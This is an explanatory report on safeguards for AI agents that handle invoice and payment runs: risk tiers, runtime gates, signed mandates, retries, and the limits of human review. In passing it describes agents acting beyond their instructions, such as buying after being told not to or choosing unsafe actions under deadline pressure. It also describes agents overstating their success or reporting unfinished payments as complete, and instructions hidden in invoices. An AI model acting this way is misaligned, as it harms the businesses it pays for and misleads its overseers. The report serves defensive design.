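Payment errors vary in how much money they lose, unlike errors on a mathematics test where every question is worth one mark, so the invoice that is easiest to read may be the one most worth checking. Suppose extra checking lowers the chance of an error on a clearly printed $2 million invoice from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If 80% of the money can be recovered and fixing the error costs $50, the extra checking saves $360 on average. On a smudged $300 invoice, the same checking might cut the chance of an error from 10% to 4%, but it would save only $6.60 on average. An agent that did extra checking only where it was uncertain would check the smudged invoice.

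Difficulty still matters, because extra work is useful only if it prevents errors. With a fixed budget and equally expensive upgrades, the best rule is to upgrade the tasks with the highest value of:

cost of an error × fall in the chance of an error

### An experiment in allocating by stakes

The benefit of extra work is hard to predict, so *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the harm an error would do is enough on its own to guide the choice of configuration. The test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. A language model that could see the correct solution graded each problem by the harm a wrong fix would do. The lowest grade covered cosmetic faults, and the highest covered silent data corruption, security holes and irreversible deletions. These grades had almost no correlation with difficulty.

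A small model then predicted the grades from the problem reports alone. The researchers gave a quarter of the problems to stronger AI systems and the rest to weaker ones, and compared several ways of choosing that quarter.

| Problems given to the stronger systems | High-harm problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Predicted to be hardest | 29.0% | 18.1% |
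| Predicted to do most harm if wrong | 51.1% | 18.4% |
| Hardest according to actual results | 6.8% | 5.4% |

Using stronger systems for the problems where failure would do the most harm solved far more of the critical problems on the same budget, but hardly any more problems overall. The gain came from moving effort away from less critical problems. Choosing the problems that had proved hardest did worst, because even the stronger systems could not solve many of those problems.

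The method also worked when He and colleagues gave one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight attempts at each critical problem and one at each of the others. But they counted a problem as solved if any of the eight attempts passed its tests. An invoice agent has no such tests to identify the right attempt, so it would probably gain less from repeated attempts.

Choosing by harm is also less useful when all errors are about equally harmful or when stronger systems add little. In the experiment, stronger systems helped little on FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. On a mathematics test, where harder problems gained more from extra work, choosing by difficulty was better unless the worst errors were about 30 times as harmful as the mildest. Invoice amounts can easily differ by more than that. But the experiment measured estimated harm, not actual losses.

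Models can't be relied on to adjust their own amount of reasoning to the potential harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only about 20% more reasoning on the high-harm problems than on the low-harm ones, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 31% more, and a small Qwen model showed no relationship between harm and reasoning length. Newer models may adjust more.

### Combining stakes and uncertainty

An agent can decide how to handle a step by considering both the chance of failure and whether the action changes something. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a system in which a small model on the user's own device proposes each action. Depending on the estimated chance of failure, the system carries out the action, checks it again or sends it to a larger model. It requires a lower chance of failure before carrying out actions that change something. Fixed authorisation rules can override these decisions,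 so the agent can't exceed its permissions however low the estimated chance of failure. Such systems match the agents described in Xu's survey of the field, *AI Agent Systems* (2026), which reason little before a harmless query but gather evidence or ask a person before a payment.

An agent's uncertainty alone is a weak guide to where it needs help. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) compared the results of stepping in at different points of the same task. The steps where agents seemed most uncertain were barely more likely to be the ones where stepping in helped most, and signals that predicted failure better did not lead to greater improvements.

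Criticality can also affect which actions an agent chooses. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives each tool a penalty of 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium or high risk, so that an agent prefers a short series of safer steps to one irreversible step. For example, it would search and read rather than delete something if either would achieve the goal. But five medium-risk steps carry a higher penalty than one high-risk step, so the agent would then prefer the high-risk step. The method also depends on correct risk labels, and according to the paper, where the labels come from matters as much as the rule that uses them.

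### Who decides what is critical?

A tool's supplier can label its properties, such as whether it only reads data, but doesn't know how each customer will use it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compared suppliers' labels under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, with its own five-level scale of reversibility. The labels and the scale differed on 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, the labels would have let the agent act without the approval that the scale required.

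The researchers' ratings aren't a reliable standard either. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help and agreed with only 75. He rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than the researchers had, and six as easier. Many disagreements concerned questions that a firm also has to settle, such as whether an action still counts as reversible if only someone else can undo it, or if an outsider may have seen the result. When the researchers' system doesn't recognise a tool, it assigns it to the strictest class, which is a sensible default for payments.

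The team that runs an agent may know the work best, but it has a reason to choose a low tier, because low tiers require fewer approvals and less testing. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and treat any claim without evidence as unprofiled. A firm could also have its risk or finance department set the tiers and require that department's consent to lower one.

Putting everything in the top tier isn't safe. The small model that He and colleagues used identified 39 of the 44 high-harm problems and rated none of the other five as low harm. But more than half of the problems it flagged as high-harm belonged in a lower grade. Such false alarms do little harm if they only trigger more computation, but they can be harmful if each one goes to a person. In the model of reviewer fatigue in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, escalating everything is less safe than escalating only some actions.

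The agent is a poor choice for classifying how critical a task is. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing agents' risks, argues that language models alone can't provide reliable or accountable risk scores. Agents also misjudge their own success. In one test in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted it had succeeded on 77% of tasks when it had succeeded on only 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work made their estimates more accurate, but they remained overconfident.

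Pressure to finish a task can lead an agent to take a risky action. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped 20 models at dangerous points in a task and asked each for its next action. Leading models chose an unsafe action 5% to 7% of the time when they could fulfil the request safely, and 27% to 40% of the time when they couldn't. An invoice agent could face the same situation if it is told to pay a supplier by Friday but can't verify the supplier's new account. So an agent can reasonably suggest a higher tier for a step, but it shouldn't be able to choose a lower one.

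### Splitting payments and adding up small actions

Fraudsters can get around a $10,000 cap by keeping each payment below it. An agent may do the same without bad intent, for example by paying a $27,000 order in three $9,000 payments because the supplier billed it that way.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent with a limit of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. The agent makes three $90 purchases. Each passes the per-purchase check, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. A better per-purchase check can't catch this, because that requires information about the earlier purchases.

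Warnings can disappear in the same gradual way. In another of the paper's examples, an insurer sends any application with at least three irregularities to a senior person. An agent finds four, but later decides that two addresses are the same property, that one past loss is a duplicate and that a difference in floor area is too small to matter. Each decision is reasonable, but only one irregularity remains, so the case never reaches the senior person. To prevent this, the insurer can count the irregularities in the original documents, so that the agent's later decisions don't affect who reviews the case. These examples are invented, so they don't show how common the problem is. Most of the paper's authors work for a company called RunCtrl.

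A running total of irreversibility is the simplest defence. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (fully irreversible). When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and get authorisation again.

A company could do this with money. Suppose the invoice agent may write off differences of less than $20 between an invoice and an order. No single write-off matters, but 500 of them at $15 each would cost $7,500. With a limit of $1,000 a month, the agent would have to ask a clerk after about 66 write-offs. The total has to cover every agent and every session. Otherwise, two agents could each spend the full budget, or a restart could reset an agent's total to zero.

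### When the stakes change during a task

The right tier can change during a task. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurer that refers customers with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the agent continues without a referral. A later document adds $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000, but the check has already run. The insurer therefore needs to repeat the check on the final total, just before it commits to a quote.

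Reversibility can change too. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that uses the current state of the records to judge whether an action is reversible, so the same tool call can pass at one time and fail at another. For example, an edit to the payment batch is less critical in the morning than a minute before the bank's deadline.

An action can also become riskier because of what the agent has already read. For example, an agent that has just opened confidential files might email their contents to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi's system puts such an action in the strictest class once the agent has read data, unless the recipient is on an approved list. In recordings of agents under attack, this rule would have stopped the relevant action for approval in all 29 cases, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before any change to data. Across 1,209 normal runs, it would have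 required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

The extra protection therefore added little burden, but all 11 additional cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak. The recordings also came from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and can't show how people would have responded to the requests.

### A routing table for the invoice run

The table below gives one possible set of rules for the company's invoice agent. Software outside the agent uses the company's own records to select the row, and does so again immediately before any money moves. If an action fits more than one row, the strictest row applies. Invoice checks use the same setting as the payment they lead to, because an error in even an easy check could misdirect the money.

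The $1,360 boundary between the fast and slow settings comes from the earlier break-even calculation, and the $10,000 boundary is the spending cap. An account counts as established if nobody has added or changed it in the past 90 days.

| What the agent is about to do | Setting | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a colleague's question about an invoice | Fast | The agent |
| Write off a difference of less than $20 | Fast | The agent, up to $1,000 a month in total |
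| Pay up to $1,360 to an established account | Fast | Fixed rules release the payment, and a clerk audits a sample |
| Pay $1,360 to $10,000 to an established account | Slow | Fixed rules release the payment, and a clerk audits a sample |
| Bring a supplier's payments over 30 days above $10,000 | Slow | A clerk approves the payment |
| Pay any amount to a new or recently changed account | Slow | A clerk confirms the account with the supplier and approves the payment |
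| Change a supplier's bank details | Slow, and the agent can only draft the change | A clerk confirms the change and enters it |
| Change a spending limit or who may approve payments | Closed to the agent | The finance director |
| Do anything the rules don't recognise | The agent stops | A clerk handles it until the finance department assigns a tier |

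## How can an action be checked before it takes effect and undone afterwards?

A routing table like the one above has no effect unless software enforces it before the money moves. A trading signal can be wrong without transferring any assets, as Gong notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), but a payment instruction changes rights and obligations.

### One payment from proposal to settlement

Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay $8,400 to a packaging supplier whose bank details have been the same for years. The company has made no other payments to this supplier in the past 30 days, so the routing table lets fixed rules release the payment without a clerk.

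| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent matches the invoice to the order and the delivery, then submits a request with the supplier, account, amount, currency, date and invoice number |
| Gate | Separate software compares the request with the company's rules and records |
| Queue | The payment waits for the 4 p.m. batch, and the company can still cancel it |
| Execution | A payment program repeats the most important checks and sends the instruction to the bank |
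| Settlement | The supplier's bank receives the money |
| Reconciliation | The next morning, another program compares the company's records with the bank's |

The agent carries out only the first stage. It has no key to the bank account, so it can't skip the gate by sending the instruction itself. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for building controls around agents, includes the same restriction.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the records that the gate uses. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns about agents that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, jobs that companies usually divide among several people. Such an agent could add a false supplier to the approved list, and the gate would then allow a payment to that supplier's account.

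### Singapore's SAFR framework

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a general design for such a gate with banks and technology companies. Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) puts a check between every decision an agent makes and the action that follows. It has four components, according to *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

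| Component | What it does | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Matches each proposed action to a registered agent | Confirms that the request comes from the invoice agent |
| Controls repository | Holds rules from company policy, regulation, product terms and users' mandates | Holds the $10,000 limit and the approved accounts |
| Disposition engine | Compares the action with the rules and selects an outcome | Releases, escalates or refuses the payment |
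| Audit log | Records every decision in a form that reveals later tampering | Shows which rules the $8,400 payment passed |

The components share one structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The disposition engine then selects one of four outcomes, shown here with examples from the invoice run:

- **Execute:** the $8,400 payment goes ahead because it meets every rule.
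- **Observe:** a payment goes ahead, but the system flags it for monitoring because the amount is high for that supplier.
- **Escalate:** a clerk decides, because the supplier's account changed last week.
- **Deny:** nothing happens, because the agent tried to raise its own spending limit.

Observing offers little protection for irreversible payments, because the money is gone by the time anyone looks at the flag. It is more useful for actions that are easy to undo, or for testing a new rule before it starts to block payments.

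A firm can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. The agent can produce the record before each action, or a gateway can intercept the requests an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway is probably safer for payments because it examines the actual request. A record the agent writes could differ from what the agent then does, unless the payment program refuses any instruction that doesn't match an approved record.

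SAFR is a model that firms can adapt. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will require. Companies including Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and OCBC contributed use cases, which show where firms have applied the design but don't measure how many wrong actions it stops.

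SAFR also doesn't show outsiders what a particular agent is allowed to do. Hsu and colleagues see such gates and their Agent Reliability Profile as two halves of one mechanism. The Profile states the agent's limits in a form others can examine, and the gate enforces them.

### Three kinds of check

A gate can apply fixed rules, use a model's judgment, or compare the action with a mandate, a record of what someone has authorised the agent to do.

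| Check | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The account must be on the approved list | Gives the same result however persuasive the request is | Passes a bad decision that fits the rule |
| Model-based check | A second model judges whether a letter looks forged | Can detect problems that are hard to define in advance | Makes mistakes, and an attacker can mislead it |
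| Comparison with a mandate | The finance director has authorised up to $3.5 million for this month's run | Links the action to a person's permission | Depends on the mandate being right |

For riskier actions, IMDA recommends fixed rules rather than written instructions to the agent. For example, if an agent must not use a certain tool, the firm should block the tool instead of telling the agent to avoid it. IMDA considers model-based checks more suitable for risks that are hard to put into rules, such as harmful content.

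Fixed rules resist persuasion because they don't interpret language. If an account number isn't on the approved list, the rule blocks the payment, however urgent or convincing the request. *APort Vault* (2026), a paper by the designers of one rule-based payment gate, reports that none of 879 attempts to defeat the gate in a contest won the $5,000 prize.

A bad decision can satisfy every fixed rule. Suppose the packaging arrives damaged and the agent overlooks the warehouse's note about it. The supplier is genuine, the account is on the list, and the amount matches both the order and the delivery, so an $8,400 payment that the company should have withheld passes every check. A trading limit likewise allows a foolish order if its size is within the limit.

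A model that reads the warehouse's note might catch the damaged delivery, but model-based checks also raise false alarms. Suppose the company receives 4,800 invoices a year, four of them forged, and a model catches 90% of forgeries while wrongly flagging 2% of genuine invoices. It would catch three or four forgeries and flag about 96 genuine invoices. If each flag blocked a payment outright, dozens of honest suppliers would go unpaid. It therefore makes sense to escalate an action for review when a model flags it, and to deny it outright only when it breaks a fixed rule.

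Fraudsters can also send many versions of a forged letter. If each has an independent 10% chance of getting past the model, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will. A rule that compares account numbers would reject all 20, so a model's approval shouldn't override a fixed rule.

### Instructions hidden in an invoice

A fraudster can hide instructions for the agent in an invoice, perhaps in white text that a person wouldn't notice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because a language model processes its instructions and the documents as text in the same context, and it doesn't always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text.

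More reasoning alone doesn't solve this problem. A model that reasons for longer may notice that an instruction is odd, but if it accepts the instruction as genuine, it will carefully work out how to follow it. Models used for voting or checking are also vulnerable when they read the same invoice.

*Context Is Not Authority* (2026) distinguishes whether text is relevant and factually correct from whether it gives an agent authority to act. For example, an invoice may truthfully state that a supplier has changed banks. That is a reason for a clerk to confirm the new account, but it doesn't give the agent permission to pay into it.

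A firm can also limit the effect of hidden text by having invoices read by a model that has no tools and can return only the supplier, account number, amount and invoice number. A fixed program then compares these four values with the firm's records. Hidden text might still falsify the amount, which the program could catch by checking it against the order. It could not add a command to change the supplier's details, because the message has no field for one. IMDA similarly recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text.

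Attackers may also take over a company's own AI tools. The hackers who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 hijacked an AI tool as one step in the theft, according to a November 2026 Futurism report on the exchange's investigation. A hijacked agent could pass an identity check because it is registered, so a firm also needs to limit what each of its agents can do.

### A payroll agent with a signed mandate

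Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. In IMDA's case study, the human resources director issues a digital mandate before each run. The mandate sets out which employee records the agent may use, the rates of government contributions, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total of the bank transfer, which is the base salary bill plus a margin.

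The agent never sees salaries, identity numbers or bank details. These stay in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware that other programs can't read. The agent works with reference codes, and the protected area does the calculations that need the private data. The protected area also checks every action against the mandate, and blocks and records any that fall outside it. Hidden instructions in an expense claim can't make the agent reveal a salary, because the agent doesn't have it.

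The mandate can't catch every payroll error. If the base salary bill were $500,000 and the margin 5%, the agent could transfer up to $525,000. A mistaken expense payment of $4,000 could fit within that total, so the company also needs the separate limits on each type of claim. A smaller margin would catch more errors but would also block more correct runs, for example in a month with many business trips. The case study doesn't report how many errors the system has prevented.

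### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for online shopping, where the buyer, the shop and the payment company all need evidence of what the buyer authorised. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy a printer for no more than $300 while she is away. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open mandate that states her limits. A trusted screen, which a language model may not operate, shows her the mandate, and she approves it.
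2. The signed mandate contains the agent's public key, which ties it to that agent. AP2 recommends that it expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent finds a printer for $280, and the shop signs a record of the exact basket and price.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for this one purchase. It includes a hash of the shop's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the basket or the price.
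5. The shop and the company that supplies her payment details each check the purchase against her limits, then the payment goes ahead.

AP2 uses separate mandates for the purchase and the payment, but both follow these steps. If the manager were present, she would approve the final basket herself. Ordinary program code must perform the checks even if a language model handles the shop's conversation with the agent.

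The agent may not use the open mandate for a second purchase unless it has received a rejection of the first. This rule stops the agent from buying several printers that each cost less than $300.

The specification covers checkout purchases, but a company could use the same idea for supplier invoices. The finance director could sign a mandate for the month, and the gate could allow only payments within it. The agent's authority would then be the overlap of several permissions, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes for bank customer service. If the mandate allows payments up to $10,000 but the clerk who started the run may spend only $5,000, the agent's limit is $5,000.

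### What a valid mandate does not prove

A valid signature doesn't prove that the mandate expresses what the user wanted. The agent drafts the mandate, so it could write $3,000 where the office manager said $300. If she approves the draft without noticing, all the later checks will use the wrong limit. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded that valid signatures alone don't ensure that an AP2 purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information the agent used beforehand. They tested this on a system they built, because no complete public version of AP2 was available.

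The mandate also does not prove that the purchase was sensible. The agent may buy a $280 printer when an equally good one costs $150, or rely on a false product description.

Some systems have no mandate for the particular task. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access to the shop that the user granted weeks earlier. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. Luitel proposes giving each task its own reference and signed limits, which the shop checks before it accepts the order.

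AP2 provides some of this evidence but does not specify how long companies must keep it, how others can retrieve it or who bears the loss. The standards are also still changing. In April 2026 Google and Mastercard handed AP2 and a related system, Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops login standards. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is working on a separate framework for card payments, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

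### Checking again at the moment of payment

The facts behind an approval can change before the payment goes out. The gate might approve the $8,400 payment at 10 a.m., and the packaging supplier might report at noon that someone has broken into its bank account. If the payment program relies on the morning's approval, it will still send the money at 4 p.m.

IETF's *Payment Execution Finality* (2026) addresses this gap. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal to the body that develops internet standards, and has no official status as a standard. It points out that an agent can have current access, a correct payment message and a genuine mandate even though nobody has checked whether this exact instruction may settle now. For instance, a firm may have withdrawn its approval of an account, or an agent may be carrying out a payment that the firm approved for a different agent.

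The check has to cover the details as well as the timing. In *AI-GRACE*, an approval applies to a particular payee, amount, currency and payment date, and any change requires a new approval. The program that sends the money compares the instruction with the approval and with the firm's current policy. For the packaging invoice, it would check again that the account is approved, the invoice is unpaid and the mandate is valid.

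Several agents working at the same time can together exceed a spending limit, even if each payment passes the check. Suppose the company has paid a supplier $6,000 in the past 30 days, and two agents each propose another $3,500. If the gate checks each payment against the $4,000 left under the $10,000 limit, both pass and the total reaches $13,000. To prevent this, the gate can reserve the first $3,500 before it considers the second request, which then exceeds the remaining $500.

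### Retrying without paying twice

A run of 400 payments may stop halfway because a program crashes or a connection fails. The company can save the status of each payment in a database so that a restarted run continues from the right place. The agent's context is a poor record of progress because it may be incomplete after a restart.

The difficult case is a payment request that gets no reply. The bank may never have received it, or may have made the payment and failed to confirm it. If the program sends the request again, it may pay twice, but if it gives up, the supplier may not get paid. Suppose 1% of requests get no reply and half of those payments have gone through. Resending every unanswered request would cause two double payments in each run of 400, worth $16,800 on average.

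A request identifier prevents most duplicate payments. The program attaches a unique code to each payment and uses the same code if it has to repeat the request. A bank or payment company that supports such codes recognises the repeat and returns the original result without paying again. Programmers call such a request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

The company has to create and save a payment's identifier before the first attempt. If the agent invents a new one for each attempt, the bank will treat each request as a separate payment. A code based on the supplier and invoice numbers avoids this, with an extra number for invoices that the company pays in instalments. Payment companies may delete old identifiers, sometimes after a day, so a run that restarts after a weekend shouldn't rely on them.

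If the result is still unclear, *AI-GRACE* puts the payment on hold until a person or system has compared it with the bank's records. It also limits how often the agent can repeat work. Request identifiers can't catch a bill that a supplier sends again under a new invoice number, so the company also has to look for payments with the same supplier, order and amount.

### Cooling-off periods and automatic stops

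A cooling-off period gives people time to discover a problem while they can still cancel the payment, but it only helps if someone uses that time to check. For example, the company could wait three working days after a change of bank details before it pays the new account. It would also notify the supplier at its old address and telephone number, because a fraudster who supplied the new account may have supplied new contact details too.

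Since October 2024, British law has also let banks delay a payment for up to a further 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Delays hold up payments to honest suppliers too, so a company should reserve long ones for payments with warning signs, such as a new account.

An automatic stop halts the whole run when something looks wrong. The company might set it to trigger if the run's total exceeds the value of all open invoices, or if several suppliers suddenly share a bank account. *AI-GRACE* blocks new payments when a required control or the record of actions fails. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if its approvers are unreachable or no approval policy covers it.

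A stop has to halt the agent and freeze the payment queue, because the agent may already have added payments to it. It also has to withdraw the agent's permission to add more. The company needs another way to make urgent payments, or a false alarm could leave its staff unpaid.

Sending a few payments first can limit the loss from an error that affects a whole group. In the earlier example, a mistaken rule about foreign account numbers misdirected 80 payments worth $672,000. If the company had sent five of them and waited for those suppliers to confirm receipt, it would have put only $42,000 at risk.

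### Which payments can be recalled?

After a payment is sent, the chance of getting the money back depends partly on the type of payment. The table summarises the usual rules for several payment systems. ACH is the American network for routine bank transfers, and SEPA is its European counterpart for payments in euros.

| Payment | Can the sender recall it? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment still in the company's queue | Yes, the company can cancel it | Until the company sends the batch |
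| American ACH transfer | For certain errors, such as a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient | Five banking days after settlement |
| American wire transfer through Fedwire | No, but the sender's bank can ask for the money back | Final once the receiving bank gets the money |
| American instant payment through FedNow or RTP | No, but the sender's bank can ask for the money back | Final within seconds |
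| SEPA transfer | The sender's bank can request a recall, which may fail | Ten banking days for duplicates and technical errors, 13 months for fraud |
| Card payment | The cardholder can dispute it on grounds such as fraud or non-delivery | Often 120 days |
| Cheque | Yes, the company can ask its bank to stop it | Until the bank pays it |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | Usually not, unless the recipient returns it | Final once the network confirms it |

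Even when the time limit is long, a recall request that meets it may recover nothing, because a fraudster can empty an account within minutes. A payment to a fraudster may also not count as an error that the company can reverse under ACH rules, because the company meant to pay that account. The company's bank would then have to ask the fraudster's bank to return the money.

The type of payment should therefore affect how carefully the agent works. In the earlier break-even example, the company recovered 80% of a wrong payment, so the slow setting was worth its cost for payments above $1,360, and human review for those above about $114,000. If the company could recover only 20% of an instant payment, the thresholds would fall to about $340 and $28,500. These recovery rates are invented, but a company can estimate its own from past errors. It can also choose a slower payment method for new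 suppliers to have more time to notice mistakes.

### Reconciliation with bank records

A recall is possible only if someone notices the error in time. If the company compares its records with the bank's once a month, it may discover a duplicate ACH payment weeks after the five-day limit has passed. A daily comparison would leave several days to act.

The comparison should use data directly from the bank rather than the agent's own summary, because an agent that has taken a shortcut may report a payment as complete when it isn't. A simple program can look for payments that appear in only one set of records and for amounts that differ. It can also resolve cases where the bank never replied to a request.

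Reconciliation won't reveal a payment to a fraudster's account if both sets of records contain that account. A company can find such a payment by comparing its payments with its suppliers' statements, since the real supplier will still list the invoice as unpaid. This takes longer, so the company also needs to confirm new accounts before it pays them.

### Compensating actions

If nobody can reverse an action, the company may be able to offset it with another, which engineers call a compensating action. After paying the packaging supplier twice, it could deduct $8,400 from the next bill. But compensation may not restore the original position. If a trading agent buys $500,000 of shares by mistake and the price falls 0.5% before it can sell them, the firm loses $2,500 plus fees. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* describes this problem as most serious for agents that can transfer money,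 because completed payments are irreversible.

The order of the steps can reduce the need for compensating actions. Before it sends money, the company should finish steps that might fail, such as checking the budget and saving the payment record. It should then send the money, and email the supplier only after the bank confirms the payment. If the email fails, the program can send it again without affecting the payment.

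Compensating actions can cause new errors. If one agent asks the packaging supplier for an $8,400 refund while another deducts the same amount from the next bill, the company recovers the money twice. Refund requests and deductions should therefore go through the same gate as payments, with one identifier for each error.

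## Does human approval catch agents' mistakes?

In the routing table for the invoice run, a clerk must approve large payments and payments to new accounts, because a person might notice problems that fixed rules miss. The earlier cost calculations used an invented figure, that a reviewer catches 70% of the remaining errors. In experiments, reviewers have caught from 14% to about 75% of errors, depending on how often errors occur and what the reviewer sees.

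### Three ways to involve a person

| Form of oversight | In the invoice run | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A clerk approves all 400 payments | Any error the clerk notices | Almost every payment is correct, so the clerk may stop reading |
| Approving exceptions | A clerk approves only new accounts and large payments | Errors in the payments that reach the clerk | Errors in the other payments go through |
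| Reviewing afterwards | A clerk checks a sample the next day | Repeats of the same error | The money has already gone |

A person can also approve work partway through a long task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents and repair the agents' mistakes. If an agent asks for confirmation only at the end, one early mistake can force people to redo everything after it. The researchers calculated when to pause by weighing the time a check takes against the time it could save. Participants finished 13.5% faster with these intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. In the invoice run, the agent could pause after matching the invoices and before building the payment batch. These results concern speed and preference, not how many mistakes people notice.

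### Why rare errors are hard to catch

If one payment in 2,000 is wrong, a clerk who reviews 100 payments a day will see an error about once every 20 working days. A clerk who approved every payment without reading the invoices would still make the right decision 99.95% of the time.

The clerk also gets little feedback. When a wrong payment goes through, nothing happens until a supplier complains, perhaps weeks later and to somebody else.

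Rare errors also make it hard to tell how well the clerk catches them. About 12 errors a year would reach this clerk. If the clerk caught eight, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%, and the company would know about the other four only if it discovered them some other way.

A better agent makes the clerk's job harder because errors become rarer. If the agent made one error in 20,000 payments, the clerk would review a faulty payment about once every 200 working days. A company therefore can't assume that its reviewers will still catch the same share of errors after the agent improves.

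### How often people approve agents' requests

The most detailed published figures come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to judge. A quarter of interactive sessions avoid the requests altogether by starting in a mode that skips permission checks.

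Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

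An automated check, in which a model examines each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Six testers refused a command that the check had allowed, so requiring both the tester and the check to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures when it made the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. A clerk who knows the suppliers and has to answer for the payments may be more careful. But a forged invoice may be harder to spot than the obviously dangerous commands in the test, because it is designed to look normal.

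Poorly designed approval requests probably contribute to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

### Experiments on automation bias

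Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It affects experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment with planted errors in which very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

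*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, on a task much like reading invoices. Its 2,784 participants each checked ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right, whether people who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

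People who had to supply corrections flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes towards AI, measured in an earlier survey, predicted performance best, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

Reviewers may also be confident about work they have not checked well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with help from a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed those tests but contained a hidden error in the other two. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

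Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skilled programmers caught more errors, but people who often used agents did no better than others.

A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden error came straight after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24 errors. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. These numbers are small. Some tasks were also much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

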